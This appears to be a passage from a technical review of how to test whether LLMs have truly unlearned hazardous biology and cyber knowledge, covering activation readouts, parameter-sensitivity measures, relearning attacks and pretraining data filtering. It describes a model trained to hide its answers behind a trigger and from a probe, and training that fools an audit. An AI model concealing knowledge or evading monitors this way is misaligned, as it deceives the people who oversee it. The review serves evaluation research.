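*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, by Hiskias Dingeto, adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The method uses questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction, w. For a new question, it picks the option whose activation x gives the highest x · w.

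Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that picked out concealed answers 82% of the time. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded near the output.

As one control, Dingeto tested the readout only on questions that had not been used to set its direction. Adding the direction to the activations for a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the model uses this information.

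A further control checked for probes that only read the model's output. When a question has two options and the model is lying, the right answer is the one it didn't give. One probe scored 98.5% this way but fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies, a test the readout passed.

Articles have no answer options, so the free-form results are more relevant here. Dingeto sampled several answers to each trivia question from the model and used the readout to choose among them. On questions where an honest model had produced both right and wrong answers, the readout chose a right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% for chance, 54% for a method that used only the text of the answers, and 56% for one that relied on the consistency of the model's own answers. The activations therefore carried information about the right answer that repeated sampling did not reveal.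 An article could state a wrong date even when the model's activations favoured the right one.

For a model trained to conceal its answers, the readout was right 74% of the time, but the text-only method reached 68%, so most of that accuracy didn't require access to the model's internals. Measuring how strongly the model recognized any of the candidates worked better. Given one question whose answer the model was hiding and one whose answer it didn't know, this measure ranked the first higher 77.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. A comparison method based on behaviour did so about 65% of the time. The free-form measure has been tried on only one model and only on factual questions.

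### Concealing is different from unlearning

The concealing model had learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly when it didn't. Its knowledge was intact and usable, and only the last stage of answering changed. Unlearning can alter the internal processing that a readout depends on, as RMU does by design. A readout that exposes a model concealing its answers may therefore fail on an unlearned model.

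Also, some of the candidate answers came from the concealing model with its trigger on. An unlearned model has no trigger, and if it never writes the right answer, the readout can't select that answer unless someone supplies it as a candidate.

Dingeto calls knowledge concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out, and erased if none can. Knowledge can be erased in this sense without being removed from the model. In public versions of Zephyr-7B that Dingeto counts as cases of erasure, recognition of biology answers fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO. But when Doshi and Stickland retrained a Zephyr model on general web pages, it regained almost all of the biology score it had lost to RMU.

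Training can also produce a low reading without removing the knowledge. Dingeto trained one model to hide its answers from both the user and the readout. Recognition fell to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for unknown questions, but the model still answered 71% of the questions correctly when given the trigger. More powerful probes did not detect the knowledge either.

### Other readouts find more

How much knowledge researchers find in a model after RMU depends partly on the probe they use. Earlier tests with linear probes suggested that RMU left little to find. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder at each layer to write answers in words, using 80% of the forget questions, and tested it on the other 20%. The decoders recovered more hazardous content from the RMU model than from models treated with two other unlearning methods, even though RMU had looked like the best of the three on multiple-choice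 WMDP biology questions, with a score of 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5%.

Testing the decoder on new questions rules out simple memorization of the answers, but it may have learned enough about the subject from the training answers to guess some of the new ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not describe a comparison with a reference model given the same decoders.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, do use a reference model, in an audit of 398 public models that had unlearned TOFU's authors. Their method translates activations from the middle and later layers into words. They asked about an author without giving the name, kept the questions where the model didn't produce it, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten top-ranked words inside the model. If A is the share of questions where it was, their score is

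(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

A score of 0 matches the reference model and 1 matches the original. A was above the reference level in 85% of the models, and the median score was 0.69. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0 for NPO, so RMU looks poor on this test, although Dingeto's readout detected almost nothing after RMU. The two tests used different subjects and probes, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

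These readings partly predict how a model will respond to retraining. Song and colleagues retrained some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer training steps (rank correlation −0.70). Scores correlated more weakly with the share of answers that returned, at 0.35, and at only 0.18 among models that had passed a behavioural test of forgetting. The readings were almost useless for predicting which facts would come back.

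Song and colleagues then trained models to lower the score. It fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder for the audit to detect. A developer who uses a probe to guide unlearning therefore can't rely on the same probe to check the result.

### From activations to weights

Some researchers examine the stored parameters directly. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an early benchmark for this, ConceptVectors. It contains 285 small groups of parameters from two models, each tied to a concept such as Harry Potter. To confirm the link, the researchers added noise to each group and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. Existing unlearning methods barely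 altered these parameters and mostly suppressed their use. Hong and colleagues consider changing them necessary but not sufficient for unlearning, because knowledge of a concept may also be stored elsewhere.

In September 2026, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, by Danial Ataee and Peter Triantafillou, took a broader approach. TRIAGE measures how far unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's parameters to three kinds of text: the forgotten material, closely related material the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. For each parameter θᵢ, sensitivity is

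Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the model's prediction error on a text. Fᵢ is large if a tiny change to the parameter would alter the error a lot. This is an approximation of a quantity called Fisher information. The overall shift compares the list of sensitivities before unlearning, F, with the list afterwards, F′:

shift = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

With only two parameters, a change in sensitivities from (3, 4) to (3, 3) would be a shift of 1/5, or 20%.

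TRIAGE sorts each unlearned model into one of four classes, applying the rules in the order of this table. The examples are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned the WMDP subjects, and shifts are given in percent.

| Class | Rule | Example | Forgotten text | Related text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Every shift is below 1.5% | Obliviate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Globally destructive | General text shifts by over 1% and by at least 75% of the larger of the other two shifts | Gradient difference | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 |
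| Partially localized | Forgotten text shifts more than related text | RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 |
| Collateral dominant | Related text shifts at least as much as forgotten text | NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 |

Of twelve methods, only RMU had a partially localized effect on this model, and it barely qualified. The margins of error on 7.05% and 6.04% overlap, and for biology alone, one of the paper's tables shows the related text shifting slightly more. The classes also depend on the model, since RMU was a no-op on the larger Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B.

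### Similar scores, different changes

Gradient difference and an adaptive version of RMU both reduced Llama's WMDP scores to about chance. On general text, the shift inside the model was 11.4% with gradient difference and 0.5% with adaptive RMU. An ordinary MMLU test would also have shown this difference, since the model scored 24% after gradient difference and 60% after adaptive RMU.

The effect on related subjects was harder to detect from the model's answers. NPO reduced accuracy by 29% on hazardous questions and by 16% on related exam subjects, relative to the original scores, so it appeared selective. But the model's internal representations of related text had shifted twice as much as those of the text it was meant to forget. The same reversal occurred with three other methods. Across all twelve methods, selectivity in behaviour had almost no correlation with selectivity inside the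 model (−0.13).

It is unclear which measure to believe. Ataee and Triantafillou say the internal shift may have no practical effect, or the exam questions may have missed real damage. The test of related subjects was small, so some of the disagreement could also be noise.

They then retrained eleven of the models on 50 documents from the forget set. The RMU model's accuracy rose from 33% to 69% in biology and from 26% to 44% in cybersecurity, almost exactly matching the original model. The models from the four other methods that had changed the model without wrecking it also returned to within two points of the original scores. Because the tested facts were not held out of the retraining, the documents could have supplied some of the answers. Still, 50 documents are unlikely to have taught the RMU model the answers to more than 450 biology questions.

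Three globally destructive models gained at most 1.2 points after retraining. Retraining alone would make them look like the most successful removals, but their MMLU scores were close to chance because the models had collapsed. A large shift on general text is a useful warning of collapse, but knowledge can still return after such a shift. On Zephyr, a globally destructive model regained 16.5 points.

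Among the eight models that hadn't collapsed, the shift on forgotten text also correlated with how much accuracy they regained, at 0.76. Three of them had barely changed and had nothing to regain, which may account for much of the correlation.

In separate experiments on six other unlearned models, the amount of knowledge recovered varied by technique, and higher benchmark scores often came without sound reasoning in the written answers.

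### Adding internal evidence to a set of articles

A probe can sometimes show that an unlearned model still recognizes a fact its articles leave out. With the right controls, this is good evidence that unlearning suppressed the fact rather than removing it, and it could overturn a favourable conclusion drawn from thousands of clean articles. Measures like TRIAGE's can also suggest that the articles are clean because unlearning broke the model.

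Neither kind of evidence solves the coverage problem. A readout like Dingeto's requires candidate answers, and activation patching requires the text of each fact, so someone has to decide what to look for. Articles written by the original model could supply many of the facts, but this approach would miss any they omit, and nobody appears to have tried it.

A change inside the model doesn't prove that knowledge was removed. RMU changed Llama's sensitivity to hazardous text, and the knowledge still came back. A lack of change can be hard to interpret. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the sensitivities. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that this could mean the unlearning failed, or that facts learned in a short round of extra training take very little change to remove.

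## Models trained without the hazardous text

Every test of unlearning needs a reference model that shows what can be guessed, inferred or quickly learned without having seen the material. For TOFU's invented authors, such a model takes little compute to train. For real hazardous knowledge, someone has to train two models from scratch, one on all the data and a "filtered twin" on the same data without the hazardous text. Lee and colleagues had such pairs for their imitation experiment, but the models were very small.

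### Filtering the training data

O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained twins with 6.9 billion parameters each. They wanted the filtered models to lack the biology that WMDP covers. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document and let through any that contained fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of them.
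2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the target subjects.

The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the term search flagged. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the last part of training, which contained a lot of scientific text. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

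On a labelled test set, the term search caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The filtered models therefore missed a good deal of ordinary science and probably saw a little hazardous material. Filtering hardly reduced their general ability. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

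### What an ignorant model scores

Many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the options, without the questions, and all three chose the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Removing those left 868 "robust" questions. In a second test, the team left the options out of the prompt and scored the models by the text of the answers. The table shows percent accuracy, and chance is 25% throughout.

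| Model | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust questions | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

On the full set, the strongly filtered model got about 190 more questions right than expected by chance. But it scored no better than chance when it couldn't see the options, so most of those extra correct answers probably came from hints in the options rather than from hazardous knowledge that the filter missed.

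The robust questions still contain some hints, because the team removed only questions that all three models had guessed correctly. Based on the published totals, the three models would still get 27% to 34% of the robust questions right without reading them. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%, which is barely higher.

A model that never learned the hazardous material may score about 40% on WMDP's biology questions. Developers usually aim for 25% after unlearning, and RMU brought three models down to between 31% and 34%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a score near 25% could be a sign that unlearning has disrupted the model's ability to answer at all.

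O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on forget text much as RMU does, to the unfiltered model. It then scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions than the otherwise identical models trained on filtered data. That test alone would suggest that the unfiltered model had less hazardous knowledge, even though it had been trained on the hazardous papers.

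### Retraining the twins

When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' WMDP scores did not change.

Retraining on the WMDP papers is a harder test, because those papers contain the answers. The filtered models resisted this retraining far longer than the others, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The team says they outperformed earlier defences by more than a factor of ten.

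That is still not much in absolute terms. In a later study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can run thousands, but they expect good training text to be the real obstacle, because truly dangerous material would be harder to collect than WMDP's papers.

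In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers to make them false, then mixed the results into the training of some filtered models. Those models' scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions. This matters for relearning tests because a score can rise after retraining even if the model has recovered no facts.

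### When the prompt supplies the facts

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if someone provides them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, and so did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no defence the team tried, including this one, withstood retraining combined with the abstracts.

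This is another reason to keep search off while a model writes articles. The instructions also have to leave out the missing facts. If an evaluator gave the filtered twin detailed section headings from the original model's articles, the twin might write a convincing article from the headings alone.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and tested them on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only accuracy above chance:

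remaining share = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 67%

The drop is larger than the margin of error, and scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little to remove. By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the above-chance accuracy on all of WMDP's biology questions, and all of it when the model couldn't see the options. Chen and colleagues didn't report a test without options, so the 67% of above-chance accuracy that remained could be knowledge or guesswork. They left retraining to future work.

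The team also found that a filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. Of six ways to detect harmful documents, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a description of what to flag did best on a set of test documents. But adding a prompted classifier as a second check in the real filter slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. The test documents were written by AI, and real training documents probably look different. Any hazardous text the filter misses makes the filtered model a less reliable example of a model without that knowledge.

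### One training run instead of sixteen

A developer who wanted comparison models for several subjects would have to train a new one for each combination of subjects left out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

For each sensitive subject, such as virology, GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to every layer of the model. On general text, the model learns in the usual way. On virology text, it predicts the next word using both its general weights and the virology module, but training mostly or only updates the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards. Training also occasionally switches on a random module during general text, to keep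 the model stable with any combination of modules.

GRAM has four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of code. Each can be on or off, so one run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. GRAM builds on selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed in *Beyond Data Filtering* so that learning from dangerous text would change only a removable set of parameters.

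Roland and colleagues measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text on a subject:

compute ratio = training the all-data model needed to predict equally well / its full training

A ratio of 0.5 means that a model predicts virology text as well as the all-data model did halfway through its training. In an 800-million-parameter model, deleting a subject's module made the model nearly as bad at predicting text on that subject as a model never trained on it. The comparison covered five of the sixteen configurations, each tested against a separate model trained on filtered data.

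The team then retrained the models on the missing subjects. GRAM and filtering both resisted relearning well, but a model unlearned with MaxEnt returned almost to the level of the model trained on all the data. So with the same data and attack, unlearning after training only suppressed the knowledge. In this comparison, LoRA, a standard technique for training small add-on sets of weights, did about as well as GRAM when added to a filtered model.

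Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods worked better as the models grew. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same trend for a filter that removes individual words instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, that filter made training about 7,000 times less efficient for the filtered subject.

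These improvements are relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models still do better on the subjects they were not supposed to know. A larger model can infer more from general knowledge alone, so comparing a large unlearned model with a small filtered one would make ordinary inference look like leftover knowledge.

In another experiment, the team removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering then let the unlabelled virology through as general text, while GRAM still sent much of it to the right module and removed the subject more completely. So when a filter misses some of the hazardous text, the filtered model doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never seen that text, even though researchers commonly treat filtering as the gold standard.

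GRAM is still early research. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The experiments measured text prediction, not practical tasks, and how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions is still an open question.

### Protein models and the price of relearning

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, applied filtering to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

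Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins but barely affected performance on other proteins. Without filtering, the largest models predicted the effects of mutations much better than the smallest. Models trained without viral proteins made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones. The 36% figure is uncertain (range 13% to 60%), and one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. Filters that removed only some viral families mainly affected performance on those families, so the models learned little about the missing families from the others.

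Training on the removed sequences brought even the largest filtered model back to the level of its unfiltered counterpart for $47 to $79 of computing time. The additional training used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion in the original training. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

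The costs in this study are similar to those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two seem to disagree because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with weaker defences, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker can afford. The main practical difference is that most viral sequences are public, whereas assembling a good collection of hazardous text takes experts. Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovery cost more for larger models, though they trained each model only once and used a single design.

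The filtered protein models had never seen the viral sequences, so their recovery was ordinary learning. If an unlearned model regains its knowledge for $80, that therefore does not prove the knowledge was still in the model.

When the team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, without restoring the missing material, its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

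*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that simple linear probes could find hazard-related signals in biological models despite filtering of their training data. Such a signal in an unlearned model may be something the model could have learned from harmless data.

### Why twins are rare

A $476,000 computing contract covered the training runs for *Deep Ignorance*, each of which used 128 high-end chips for about five days. The resulting models were weak by current standards because the team stopped once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology. Making a version of a leading commercial model without the hazardous text would require a second full training run, which Roland and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

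Companies that could afford to train a model without the hazardous text rarely publish details. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, called them "incredibly secretive" about their training data in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned such filtering had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't use these models as a baseline for unlearning, because they don't know what text was left out of the training data.

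O'Brien and colleagues released their models, including the unfiltered one, matching filtered ones and versions with circuit breaking, and suggest using them for research on unlearning. But the models were not trained as chatbots, and the published tests rely on multiple-choice questions or the probabilities of fixed answers. None of these studies shows what a long article by a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge looks like, or how many correct hazardous statements it would contain by luck or inference.

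For some abilities, it may be impossible to train a usable comparison model. Anthropic warns that certain dangerous skills could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A model trained without any of the text that contributes to such a skill would be too weak in ordinary science to compare with the original, but a model trained with some of that text could work out the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, and they found little benefit against general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Planning an experiment and finding a flaw in a program probably fall between these two cases, since each depends on both specialist facts and reasoning that a model learns from almost all its training text.
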